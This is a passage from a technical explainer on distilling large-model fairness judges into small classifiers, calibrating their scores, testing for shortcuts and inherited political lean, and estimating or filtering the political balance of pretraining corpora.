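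Model size did not reliably predict quality. A Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters reached 0.68, while a Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion reached 0.63. Ali and colleagues kept a strong model from each of three families (Gemma, Mistral and Llama) and had each one score every training document three times.

Wettig and colleagues reduced order effects by shuffling the list of categories and the worked examples for every page. The teacher answered with a single letter, so they could read off the probability it gave to each letter. They trained the student on all 24 probabilities, called soft labels, to preserve the teacher's uncertainty.

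When a fairness judge writes out its marks before giving a score, those marks mostly determine the score, so the probabilities it then assigns to each possible score would probably understate its uncertainty. Repeated runs give a better estimate. If four runs, two with each side named first, give a post 2, 3, 3 and 4, its soft label is 25% for a 2, 50% for a 3 and 25% for a 4, and its average score is 3.

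### Choosing a student

A team can choose from four main kinds of student. In the table, an encoder is a language model that turns a text into an embedding instead of writing a reply.

| Student | What it does | Main drawback for scoring fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words model | Adds up weights for words and short phrases | Ignores most word order, so it can't link an answer to its objection |
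| Head on embeddings | Trains a small network on the output of a fixed encoder | The embedding may have lost the detail that matters |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Adjusts the whole encoder to the task | Can learn accidental patterns in the labels |
| Small generative model | Reads the page and writes out labels | Slowest of the four |

The bag-of-words model is worth training even if nobody plans to use it. If it predicts the judge's scores nearly as well as a fine-tuned encoder does, vocabulary alone explains most of what the encoder has learned.

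Classifier heads on embeddings are attractive because most of the computing goes into the embeddings, which a team can reuse. In JQL, the head has under 1% of the parameters, and one A100 GPU produces about 11,000 annotations a minute with six heads attached. A team could add separate heads for engagement, asymmetric source treatment and genre with little extra computing.

A fine-tuned encoder with a long context window is probably the best starting point for engagement, since it can learn which details to keep. A small generative model like propella-1 makes sense if users need the individual marks as well as the score.

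### The loss functions

Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the teacher's. For scores from 1 to 5, the usual choice is the mean squared error:

L = (1/n) Σ (s_i − ŝ_i)²

Here s_i is the teacher's score for document i, averaged over runs, and ŝ_i is the student's. An error of two points adds four times as much to the loss as an error of one point.

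With soft labels, the student outputs a probability p_k for each label k, and the loss compares these with the teacher's probabilities q_k:

L = −Σ q_k log p_k

For the post with 25%, 50% and 25% on scores of 2, 3 and 4, a student that gives the same probabilities has a loss of 1.04. One that puts 90% on a 3 and 5% on each neighbour has a higher loss, 1.55, because it is too confident. But this loss ignores the order of the labels. If the teacher puts all its probability on a 2, two students that give a 2 the same probability have the same loss, even if one puts the rest on a 3 and the other puts it on a 5. Squared error is therefore the better default for the score, and soft labels suit unordered categories such as genre.

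Varshney and colleagues used focal loss, which helps when some labels are rare:

L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the correct label. With γ = 2, a common setting, the factor in front is 0.01 for a page where p = 0.9 and 0.25 for one where p = 0.5. This reduces the influence of thousands of easily classified recipe pages on training.

A fairness student has two jobs, so its loss can have two parts:

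L = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)] + c (s − ŝ)²

The teacher sets c to 1 for a contested page and 0 for any other, and p is now the student's probability that the page is contested. Because c multiplies the second part, an uncontested page such as a soup recipe helps train the contestedness check but has no effect on the fairness score.

### How closely a student copies its teacher

WebOrganizer's students are fine-tuned encoders with 140 million parameters, and their main teacher was a Llama model with 405 billion. The table shows how often the students' labels matched that teacher's.

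| Version | Topic: average | Topic: worst category | Format: average | Format: worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 80.5% |
| Without the two training stages | 91.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% | 74.1% |
| Without the page's web address | 92.1% | 86.0% | 88.9% | 80.2% |

Training in two stages helped most with the hardest format, adding 6.4 points. This is encouraging for scoring fairness, because pages that answer most objections well are probably rare. The first-stage labels from a small judge would need checking, though, since small judges can be very sensitive to order.

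These figures somewhat overstate the students' accuracy because they cover only pages on which the teacher was at least 75% sure of its label, which was 86% of pages for topic and 79% for format. On those pages, the teacher gave the same label 97% to 98% of the time after a reshuffle. Nobody compared the students' labels with human ones, so the figures measure only how well the students copy the teacher. Deciding whether a page is a tutorial is also much easier than deciding whether its author misstated an objection.

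### How a student can beat its teacher

Ali and colleagues did compare their students with people. The table gives average rank correlations with the human ratings over the 35 languages.

| Teacher | Teacher and people | Student and people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| Mistral 3.1, 24 billion | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.684 | 0.716 |

All three student models did better than their teacher models. Ali and colleagues attribute some of the gain to the students' decimal scores, which produce fewer ties than whole-number scores, and some to the quality of the embeddings.

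Averaging out errors may also help. Suppose the teacher's score for page x is

s(x) = t(x) + b(x) + ε

where t(x) is the correct score, b(x) is an error that depends on the page's features and ε is random. The student can't predict ε, so the best it can do under squared error is to learn t(x) + b(x). Distillation removes the teacher's random errors, but it passes on the systematic ones, including any political lean.

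Horych and colleagues found a similar gain. They trained a 130-million-parameter encoder on sentences labelled by a majority vote of three small open models, and compared it with the same encoder trained on human labels. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which measure the agreement between two sets of yes-or-no labels, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. BABE and BASIL are sets of news sentences labelled by people.

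| Classifier | BABE | BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Best single teacher | 0.614 | not tested |
| Majority vote of three teachers | 0.639 | not tested |
| Student, 34,000 model labels | 0.662 | 0.205 |
| Student, 3,000 model labels | 0.638 | 0.201 |
| Same encoder, 3,000 human labels | 0.678 | 0.174 |

The student scored higher than its teachers on BABE but slightly lower than the encoder trained on human labels, which had the advantage of training on other sentences from BABE. With equal numbers of labels, the gap widened to 0.04. So each human label helped more than each label from the teachers, and the student made up most of the difference by training on more labels.

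On BASIL, which neither classifier had seen, the student did better, but both did badly. Only about 17% of the sentences that either one flagged were labelled as having loaded wording. Horych and colleagues attribute part of this to their relabelling, because they counted sentences with slanted information as unbiased and both classifiers often flagged those sentences. Fairness scoring could have the same problem, because neighbouring qualities such as neutral wording and engagement are just as easy to confuse.

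### What a short window misses

Varshney and colleagues trained a head with 73 million parameters on embeddings of each document's first 512 tokens. It ran 50 times as fast as their half-billion-parameter generative student, but its share of exact matches over all the main labels was 7.5 points lower. The gap was 2.1 points for timeliness (how quickly a page goes out of date) and 17.4 points for detailed document type.

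They attribute the losses to the window, which covered only about 5% of a document. A reader can usually tell from the opening paragraphs whether a page is breaking news, but needs more of the page to judge some other qualities. The pattern of losses supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two students also differed in size and design.

Counterargument engagement is probably among the labels affected most, because objections often come late in a page, as they do in the rent-control post. This is an inference, since the taxonomy has no label for counterarguments and a limited search found no measurement of where they appear in web essays.

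The effect on scores is easy to work out. Suppose many posts open with the same kind of one-sided case, and beyond the window 40% of them answer an objection and deserve a 3, while the other 60% deserve a 1. The student can't tell them apart, so under squared error its best guess for every one of them is

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8

A developer who deletes pages below 2 would delete all of them, including those that answer an objection.

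Another result suggests the loss could be severe. Varshney and colleagues' student models also predicted the second-best category for each page, and on these labels the match fell from 89.3% to 26.0%. The case for the other side is usually the smaller part of a page too, so an embedding of the opening may barely reflect it.

The problem should be milder on ordinary pages. If 512 tokens are 5% of a document, it has about 10,000 tokens. The average in *Essential-Web v1.0* is about 1,000, so the window would cover about half of a page of average length. A team can also use a longer window, such as the 8,192 tokens WebOrganizer's encoder accepts, or embed a page in overlapping pieces and give the classifier head all the embeddings.

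The judge's quotations make the inference testable. A program can find the first quoted objection on each page and group the pages by whether it comes before or after token 512. If the student's errors are much larger on pages where it comes after, the window is too short.

### Calibrating the scores

A student also learns to score about as strictly or leniently as its teacher. In JQL, Gemma's student gave the highest scores, followed by Mistral's and then Llama's, and the teachers' scores were in the same order. The students still ranked documents very similarly, with correlations above 0.87. Because a cut-off of 3 would keep different numbers of pages depending on the teacher, Ali and colleagues set cut-offs by percentile instead.

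Percentiles work for ranking pages but not for an audit, because 30% of pages are above the 70th percentile whether the corpus is full of diatribes or careful essays. An auditor needs scores that match what people would give. The usual method is to fit a rising curve from the student's scores to the average human score, using a few hundred pages that people have rated. If people give an average of 3.1 to the pages that the student scores around 2.5, the curve converts 2.5 to 3.1.

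Yes-or-no labels need another correction when the training set was balanced. Horych and colleagues trained on a set in which half the sentences were biased, but they cite an earlier finding that about 10% of sentences in a sample of news articles were biased. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of biased sentences and wrongly flags 12% of unbiased ones. On a balanced set, 87% of its flags are correct, but that falls to 43% when 10% of the sentences are biased.

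The student's probabilities are too high for the same reason. If it trained on equal halves and the true share is π, the corrected odds are

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [π / (1 − π)]

A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. With π = 0.1, the odds fall to 0.44, a probability of about 0.31. The correction assumes that the biased and unbiased sentences in the training set are typical of their kinds. A team can check this with a random sample.

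### Testing against people

The final test should use human ratings that weren't used to choose the teacher, write its prompt or calibrate the student. Projects often fall slightly short of this. Ali and colleagues used the same 511 documents to choose the teachers and to test the students, though they had so few candidate teachers that this probably had little effect on the results. Their test sets in 35 languages are also translations of one English set, so they aren't 35 independent tests. Horych and colleagues put examples from BABE's training sentences into the teachers' prompts, so BASIL is their more independent test.

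A team with 600 rated contested pages might use 200 to choose the teacher, 200 to calibrate and 200 for the final test. It should report how well the student agrees with people, how well the teacher agrees with them on the same pages, and how well people agree with each other.

### Learning "critics say" instead of engagement

A student can pass that test and still rely on the wrong features, which researchers call shortcut learning. This could easily have happened in *Organize the Web*. The teacher's prompt included a warning against relying on simple patterns in the web address, such as "/blog/", but the students received the address without the prompt. Removing the address lowered their accuracy by 1.4 points for topic and 2.9 for format. A fairness student, like the judge, should not receive the address, because the student could learn to score the outlet instead of the document.

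A classifier can also use topic as a shortcut. Wettig and colleagues found that sampling pages to match the mix of topics and formats selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter, without using its scores, kept up to 84% of the filter's benchmark gains. A classifier can therefore look successful even if it does little more than sort pages by subject. The result doesn't show that the filter ignores quality, since science pages may well be more educational than celebrity news.

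Horych and colleagues tested the classifiers for shortcuts by editing sentences and checking whether each classifier's label changed when it should. The table shows the share of cases each one got right.

| Edit or test | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual sentence: should be unbiased | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| Replace a place name: label should stay | 98.4% | 97.1% |
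| Replace a name with a pronoun: label should stay | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Replace one minority with another: label should stay | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Add loaded words: label should become "biased" | 41.3% | 66.4% |

The classifier trained on model labels reacted much more reliably to loaded words, but it was slightly more likely to change its label when only a name or a group had changed. Each classifier was trained only once, so gaps of one or two points may be due to chance. The 15% error rate for minority groups would be a serious problem in a fairness score, because it suggests that the score can depend on who a sentence is about.

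*UNMASK* (2026) covers finding shortcuts in text classifiers and verifying that they cause the predictions. Verification is necessary because "critics say" often appears on pages that do answer critics, so a link between the phrase and high scores doesn't show that the phrase causes them. To test that, a team has to change the phrase and the answer separately.

Suppose the rent-control post introduces its main objection with "critics say". The judge gives the post a 3 because the author answers that objection but misstates another.

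| Edit to the post | Correct score |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Keep "critics say" and the objection, but replace the answer with unrelated text of the same length | 2 |
| Remove "critics say", but keep the objection and the answer | 3 |
| Add "of course, critics will disagree" at the end | 3 |
| Replace the name of the website | 3 |

The replacement text has to be as long as the answer, or the student's score might change just because the page is shorter. If 200 such edits lower the judge's scores by 1 point on average and the student's by 0.2, the student has captured only a fifth of the effect. Its scores probably depend on the phrase, or on something else that the edit left in place. Adding several thousand edited pages to the training set may help, provided the test uses different pages and different phrases.

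Holding out whole topics tests whether the student classifier has learned to score fairness or only to recognize subjects. For example, a team might train it on pages about 40 questions and test it on pages about 10 others. If its scores correlate with the judge's at 0.75 on new pages about the training questions but at 0.45 on pages about the held-out questions, much of its apparent skill depends on the topics it was trained on.

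The team should hold out whole websites for the test set. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages each. A random split would put pages from the same site in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that had only memorised which sites score well would appear accurate.

### Inheriting the teacher's lean

Distillation passes on systematic errors, so a teacher that marks down right-leaning authors will tend to produce a student that does the same. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), which trains small models on several candidate labels from a large one, warns that biased labels could lead to unfair predictions based on political orientation, among other characteristics, but it does not measure this effect. The inherited severity in JQL is more direct evidence that a student picks up its teacher's scoring tendencies.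 A limited search found no study of how much political lean passes from a fairness judge to its student.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models as annotators for social science, found that the models' biases materially distorted estimates of how common something is. It recommends treating the annotator as part of the measuring instrument. For a fairness audit, this means publishing the teacher's name, version and measured lean with the student's scores.

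To test whether the student has inherited the teacher's lean, a team runs the student on the same matched pairs used to measure the teacher's. Comparing the two leans in raw points can mislead, because students trained with squared error tend to avoid extreme scores, so their scores are less spread out. Suppose the teacher's lean is 0.22 points and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, while the student's lean is 0.18 points and its standard deviation is 0.6. The student's lean is smaller in points but larger relative to the spread of its scores, at 0.30 standard deviations compared with the teacher's 0.20. The relative lean is what matters when a developer keeps the top 30% of pages.

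A student can also develop a bias that its teacher doesn't have, for instance if its training data included few well-argued pages from one side. Comparing the two models on the same pairs would reveal this too.

A team with several teacher models can train one student on their combined votes, as Horych and colleagues did, or train a separate head for each teacher, as Ali and colleagues did. Separate heads are better for scoring fairness, because the team can send pages on which they disagree back to the large judge or to a person.

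A team could also train on matched pairs directly, by adding a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

penalty = λ (ŝ_left − ŝ_right)²

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Nobody seems to have tried this for fairness scores. The penalty might teach the student to ignore political content only in texts as tidy as the pairs, so the team would still need the usual check on real pages.

### Ageing

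A student learns only from pages that exist when it is trained. After that, new disputes arise, campaigners adopt new phrases, and language models write a growing share of pages. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) tested classifiers that sort texts by political leaning. They perform well on the kinds of text they were trained on but "fail drastically" on unfamiliar datasets. The paper's hypothesis covered both new styles and new time periods, so the result doesn't show how much the passage of time alone reduces accuracy.

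A company may also withdraw the model that produced the labels, and its replacement may be stricter or have a different bias. If a team labels recent pages with a stricter model and adds those labels to the old ones, the classifier may learn to score recent pages as less fair when only the judge has changed.

The team measures the effect of changes in the web by training the classifier on pages from older Common Crawl snapshots and testing it on newer ones, with the same teacher labelling both. It measures the effect of changing the teacher by having the old and new models score the same 2,000 pages. The second comparison requires access to the old model, which is a good reason to choose a teacher whose weights the team can download and keep.

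### When to keep the larger model

Sometimes no small classifier is good enough. Ceron and colleagues note that most work on classifying political ideology uses fine-tuned encoders, but they found that neither an established set of these nor a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer encoder, performed well on their documents. They kept their two larger prompted models instead. Their footnote on this result gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. The prompted models also made mistakes, with an average F1 score of 0.73 across left, right and neutral news articles.

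*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) fine-tuned an encoder-based classifier to label the political stance of answers written by language models. The classifier did poorly without task-specific training, but after training on 1,320 answers it reached an F1 score of 0.93 on the answers where it was at least 90% confident. The training set included four answers from every combination of prompt and model, so it covered almost every kind of answer the classifier would later label.

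Web pages are far more varied, which makes them harder to score. The students in the successful web-scale projects learned broad qualities such as topic and educational value, and fairness is subtler. If a student trained to score fairness fails on edited pages or unfamiliar questions, the team can still use it for the contestedness check, as in the two-step option.

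## Estimating a corpus's balance and filtering by score

A team that has labels for a corpus, or for a random sample of it, can report how the documents divide between political sides and delete those that score badly. Labelling errors do more damage here than on a balanced test set. Nearly all web documents are neutral, so a model that labels even a small share of match reports and product pages as political can produce more false positives than there are partisan documents. A filter that is slightly stricter with one side can leave very few of that side's documents in the corpus.

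### An audit of six datasets

The nearest published estimate is of political leaning. Ceron and colleagues sampled four pretraining datasets (the Pile, RefinedWeb, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3) and two post-training datasets, which contain example conversations used to train a model to answer. They had two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, label each document left, right or neutral, then combined the labels. On news articles, each model alone found about 50% of the left-leaning ones and the combination found 59%, so one model's label was probably enough to classify a document as left or right.

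Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29 to one. In Dolma 3, the classifier labelled 3.84% of documents as left-leaning.

The researchers also tried to check the imbalance without the classifier, by counting documents from 94 news outlets whose articles people had rated. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb and right-leaning outlets 0.22%, a ratio of about six to one. In Dolma 3 the shares were 1.09% and 0.20%. But the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. Per outlet, the ratio is only about 1.6 in RefinedWeb and 1.5 in Dolma 3, so most of the imbalance comes from the make-up of the list, which may or may not match the mix of news sites on the web. The researchers also mention restricting the check to documents that the classifier had marked left or right. If they did, the check isn't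 fully independent of the classifier.

The prompt doesn't clearly separate a document's lean from its one-sidedness. The models had to consider whether a document presents only one side and acknowledges counterarguments, but "neutral" was defined as balanced coverage with no clear partisan lean. An essay that argues for a wealth tax and answers the objections to it could therefore be labeled either neutral or leaning. The models answered with a single digit, so their answers don't show which consideration decided the label.

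### Why the first version reported a larger gap

The first version of the study, from 2025, used a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. It reported that left-leaning documents were 3 to 12 times as common as right-leaning ones.

| Dataset for OLMo 2 | Documents | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (pretraining) | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
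| Dolmino (late pretraining) | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| Example conversations | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| Preference data | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

The classifier and the datasets both changed between the two versions, and no one has published counts from both classifiers for the same dataset. An appendix to the current version repeats the old counts for the OLMo 2 data without relabelling the data. We therefore can't tell how much each change contributed to the fall from 3–12 to 1.66–6.29, though there are some hints in the published figures.

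The top of the old range, a ratio of 11.8, came from one dataset in which the classifier labeled 242 documents as right-leaning. If it had missed another 242, about 0.1% of that dataset, counting them would lower the ratio to 5.9. Without that dataset, the old range is 2.8 to 6.3, and its upper end is almost the same as the new range's.

The classifiers' errors also differed. On news articles, the old classifier labelled up to 15% of neutral articles left, and the new one up to 12%. These are upper limits, calculated from the published precision and recall by assuming that every false "left" label went to a neutral article. Fewer false "left" labels would lower the ratio, which is consistent with the direction of the change, but the size of this effect on web pages is unknown. Running the new classifier on the old samples, about a million documents, would measure this effect and take roughly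 ten days on one GPU at the reported speed.

### How errors distort a share

The classifier that Ceron and colleagues used had lower recall on left-leaning news articles than on right-leaning ones (0.59 versus 0.75). On its own, this difference would undercount left-leaning text and make the reported imbalance smaller than the true one.

False alarms can easily outweigh it. In an invented sample of 100,000 documents, 2,000 lean left, 2,000 lean right and 96,000 do neither. A classifier with the same recall wrongly labels 2% of the neutral documents left and 0.5% of them right:

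| | Labelled left | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly found | 1,180 | 1,500 |
| False alarms among neutral documents | 1,920 | 480 |
| Total | 3,100 | 1,980 |

The report would give a ratio of 1.57 to one, although the true ratio is one to one. Both false-alarm rates would look excellent on a test set where a third of the articles are neutral.

It is tempting to correct the published shares with the error rates from the news test. If π is the true share of left-leaning documents, r the recall and f the share of other documents wrongly labelled left, then

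share labelled left = r × π + f × (1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (share labelled left − f) / (r − f)

The validation table implies that f, the false-alarm rate, was about 7.8% on news. Using that rate for Dolma 3 gives a left-leaning share of (0.0384 − 0.078) / (0.59 − 0.078), or about −8%, which is impossible. At that rate, the classifier would have labelled about 7.8% of Dolma 3 left even if the corpus contained no left-leaning text, but it labelled only 3.84% left. The false-alarm rate must therefore be much lower on web pages. This makes sense because neutral news articles are usually about politics or something close to it, while neutral web pages are usually about something else.

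Recall also differed, and was higher for both sides' documents in the test on pretraining text. But that test set contained no neutral documents, so it can't give a false-alarm rate. Estimating that rate requires people to label a random sample of the corpus itself, including pages classified as neutral.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

A small human-labelled sample can correct a large machine-labelled one. Prediction-powered inference does this by adding the classifier's average error to its average label:

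corrected share = (1/N) Σ ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − ŷ_j)

Here ŷ is the machine's label, 1 for left and 0 for anything else, and y is the human label. The first sum covers all N documents in the sample, and the second covers the n randomly chosen documents that people also labelled. If the machine labels too many documents as left, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate.

Design-based supervised learning extends this to samples in which the team chooses some kinds of document more often, as long as it records the probabilities. Each human-labelled document then gets a weight w, the number of documents it stands for:

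corrected share = (1/N) [Σ ŷ_i + Σ w_j (y_j − ŷ_j)]

In an invented example, a classifier labels 200,000 documents, and people read 2,000 of them:

| Machine's label | Documents | Read by people | People say left | People say right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8,000 | 400 | 280 | 8 |
| Right | 4,000 | 400 | 12 | 320 |
| Neutral | 188,000 | 1,200 | 18 | 12 |

The machine's labels put the left share at 4% and the ratio at two to one. Among the documents it marked left, people disagreed about 120 of 400. Each of those stands for 20 documents, so 2,400 come off the total. The 12 left-leaning documents marked right stand for 10 each, which adds 120. The 18 that the machine called neutral stand for about 157 each, which adds 2,820. The corrected number is

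8,000 − 2,400 + 120 + 2,820 = 8,540

or 4.27% of the sample. The same steps give 5,240 right-leaning documents, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.63.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 2.1. It is wide because it depends heavily on the 30 partisan documents that people found among those labelled neutral. Extra money would be best spent on having people read more of the documents labelled neutral. Even so, the estimate is about as precise as one from 3,400 randomly chosen documents labelled by people alone.

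This correction works on average even with a poor classifier, which only widens the interval. It requires the team to draw the human-read documents at random, with known probabilities, from the corpus it reports on. The human labels must also be right, since the method moves the estimate towards the raters' views. Raters who all come from one side would replace the classifier's lean with their own.

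To measure fairness, y and ŷ can be scores from 1 to 5 instead of labels, with a separate correction for each side of a question. The method corrects averages, as subtracting a judge's lean does, so it does not improve a filter that deletes documents individually.

### When a filter tilts a corpus

Suppose a corpus has 60 one-sided documents for a position and 40 against it, a ratio of 1.5 to one. A developer uses a judge to find the one-sided documents and delete them, but the judge catches only 60% of those in favour and 80% of those against. Deleting the 68 documents it catches leaves 24 in favour and 8 against, a ratio of three to one, which is double the original.

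The new ratio depends on the shares that survive:

new ratio = old ratio × (share of first side kept / share of second side kept)

In the example this is 1.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 3. The formula also shows that strict filters are the riskiest, because the same gap in removal rates changes the ratio more when fewer documents are kept. A judge that removes 10% of one side and 15% of the other raises the ratio of the first side to the second by about 6%. If it removes 90% and 95%, the ratio doubles.

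A filter may remove more pages from one side because the judge has a political lean, but even a filter that makes no mistakes can tilt a corpus. Suppose a corpus has 100 pages on each side of an issue, and 50 of the first side's pages are one-sided, compared with 80 of the second's. If a perfect judge removes the one-sided pages, 50 remain on the first side and 20 on the second, a ratio of 2.5 to one. The developer may accept that tilt on the grounds that the second side's authors argue less fairly.

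Before deleting anything, a developer can measure each side's removal rate by running the filter on documents that people have already labelled by side and one-sidedness. With 100 one-sided documents per side, removal rates of 60% and 80% would each be uncertain by 8 to 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the gap between them. Detecting smaller gaps takes several hundred documents per side.

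### Removing, reweighting and labelling

The same judge does less damage if the developer gives the documents it flags half their normal weight:

| Treatment of flagged documents | For | Against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and label them | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Halve their weight | 42 | 24 | 1.75 |
| Delete them | 24 | 8 | 3 |

Reweighting also keeps every argument in the training data. A developer who has already deleted the flagged documents could restore the original ratio by training twice on each of the eight remaining documents on the weaker side, but the training data would still contain only eight authors' versions of that side's case instead of 40.

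A developer who weights documents by political side to even out a tilt can adjust only the documents the classifier finds. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 left-leaning documents and 500 right-leaning ones, and the classifier finds 590 and 375 of them, as it would with the news recall rates and no false alarms. If the developer deletes 215 of the 590 so that the flagged sets match, the corpus still contains 785 left-leaning documents and 500 right-leaning ones, because the classifier missed 410 left-leaning documents and 125 right-leaning ones.

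Labelling changes nothing as long as the labels stay in a separate file. If they are added to the training text as tags, the model can learn the judge's errors from them. In the example, the judge missed 32 documents, 24 of them in favour, and all 32 would be tagged "fair". The model would then learn what "fair" means from a set tilted three to one in favour, the same set that deletion leaves behind.

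*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment with tags of this kind. It pairs political prompts with responses written from one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labels each response with its position. After training, the experimenters give the model a label it has not seen with any of these responses, "UNBIASED". The hypothesis is that the model will then give more even-handed answers than one trained ordinarily or with shuffled labels. The shuffled labels are a good control because they show whether any improvement comes from the labels' meaning or just from seeing all four positions. Because the experiment uses generated responses to prompts, it can't show whether tags on billions of pretraining documents would have the same effect.

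A limited search found no experiment that compares removal, reweighting and labelling on the same corpus. Based on the arithmetic alone, reweighting is safer than removal when the judge's scores are uncertain.

### What else a filter removes

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats curation as an intervention on the training data, whose effects developers should estimate as they would those of any other treatment. It gives the example of toxicity filters, which may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect. A one-sidedness filter could likewise remove a disproportionate amount of text from some genres. In the OLMo 2 corpora, blogs supplied more of the right-leaning text and news outlets more of the left-leaning text. Among the 25 largest sources in Dolma, blogs accounted for 17% of right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones. If a judge gave lower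 scores to the informal style of blogs, the filter would remove a larger share of right-leaning text than of left-leaning text, even if political content had no effect on the scores.

Existing quality filters may already have such effects. OLMo 2 was pretrained on two datasets, Dolma and the more strictly filtered Dolmino. Leading news outlets supplied 7% of the right-leaning documents in Dolma but only 1% in Dolmino, whose right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. News outlets' share of left-leaning documents rose from 11% in Dolma to 14% in Dolmino. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents barely changed, from 2.8 to 3.1, so an audit that reported only this ratio would have missed a large change in the kind of conservative writing in the data. The two datasets also draw on different sources, so filtering may not explain all of the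 change.

Filtering can leave very few documents on rare topics or in support of minority positions. If a corpus contains 50 documents in favour of some unpopular reform and the filter removes 80%, ten remain, and they may all come from one website. Filtering can also deplete a whole language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a dataset of 118 million articles from state media, a category that runs from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets under government control. These outlets supply up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Deleting their articles for one-sidedness could remove almost a fifth of the web text in a language that has little to begin with.

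Filtering by source takes less computation than judging each document, but it misses much of the text it targets. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of such sites would have missed most of them.

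### Does a corpus's slant reach the model?

All this matters more if models pick up the slant of their training data. Ceron and colleagues compared the two on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For each issue, they scored a dataset's stance as

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In RefinedWeb, 839 of the sampled documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance score of 0.59. For tougher law and order, the numbers were 705 and 919, which gives −0.13. The average correlation between the data's stance scores and the models' measured stances on the same issues was 0.88.

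The correlation of 0.88 is high, but it is based on only eight issues, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The stances of the pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model trained on the Pile would match RefinedWeb almost as well as it matched its own training data. Models may absorb the stance of their corpus, or models and corpora may both reflect opinions common among people who write online and people who train models. The study includes no causal test to distinguish these explanations.

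*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* found a similar match over 32 Supreme Court cases. The models' answers followed the stance of the pretraining corpora and did not correlate strongly with public opinion in surveys. The study has the same limit, and only two of its eight models had trained on exactly the corpus it examined.

Experiments that change the training data give better evidence. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six partisan collections of news and social media posts. The models' political leanings generally shifted toward those of the text. On a test that places opinions on a social and an economic axis, each running from −10 to 10, social media posts moved RoBERTa an average of 1.60 points on the social axis, compared with 0.64 for news. On the economic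 axis, news moved it 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for social media posts. Most shifts were small, which according to the paper suggests that the bias from a model's initial pretraining is hard to change.

Waight and colleagues ran a larger experiment with Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: state-scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web text. They then gave each version the same standard training in English to follow instructions. Finally, they asked each model 144 questions about China's politics and counted how often its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

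All three sets made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted news documents, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted news documents called it a democracy, while the one trained on the same amount of web text called it an autocracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese.

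The 80% figure measures how many answers moved but not how far. A model trained on little Chinese text is also easier to influence than one trained on billions of Chinese pages. The comparison with other state-controlled news is still informative because topic and date were the same in both sets, so the difference must come from how the documents were written or how often they repeated the same phrases. Waight and colleagues suspect that consistent phrasing helps make such text influential.

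They also found signs of the same influence in commercial models. When nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within the country, the less free the press was, the more favourable models were to the government in that language. These comparisons support the experiment but can't replace it, because they don't change any training data.

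The experiments make it likely that slanted text shifts a model's answers, at least when it comes late in training and consistently favours one side. They provide much less evidence about filtering by fairness. Both sets of researchers continued training finished models, and *Better Aligned* notes that such studies reveal little about the initial phase, which is usually too expensive to repeat. Both also varied which side the text favoured. A limited search found no experiment that kept the two sides equal and varied how fairly each document treated the opposing side, so we don't know whether a corpus of fair essays produces a fairer model than a corpus of opposing diatribes.

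### Documenting a corpus or balancing it

In the first version of their audit, Ceron and colleagues suggested removing heavily politicised text before pretraining, as other researchers had done with text about biological threats. In the current version, they argue that developers should document a corpus's political content instead of trying to balance it.

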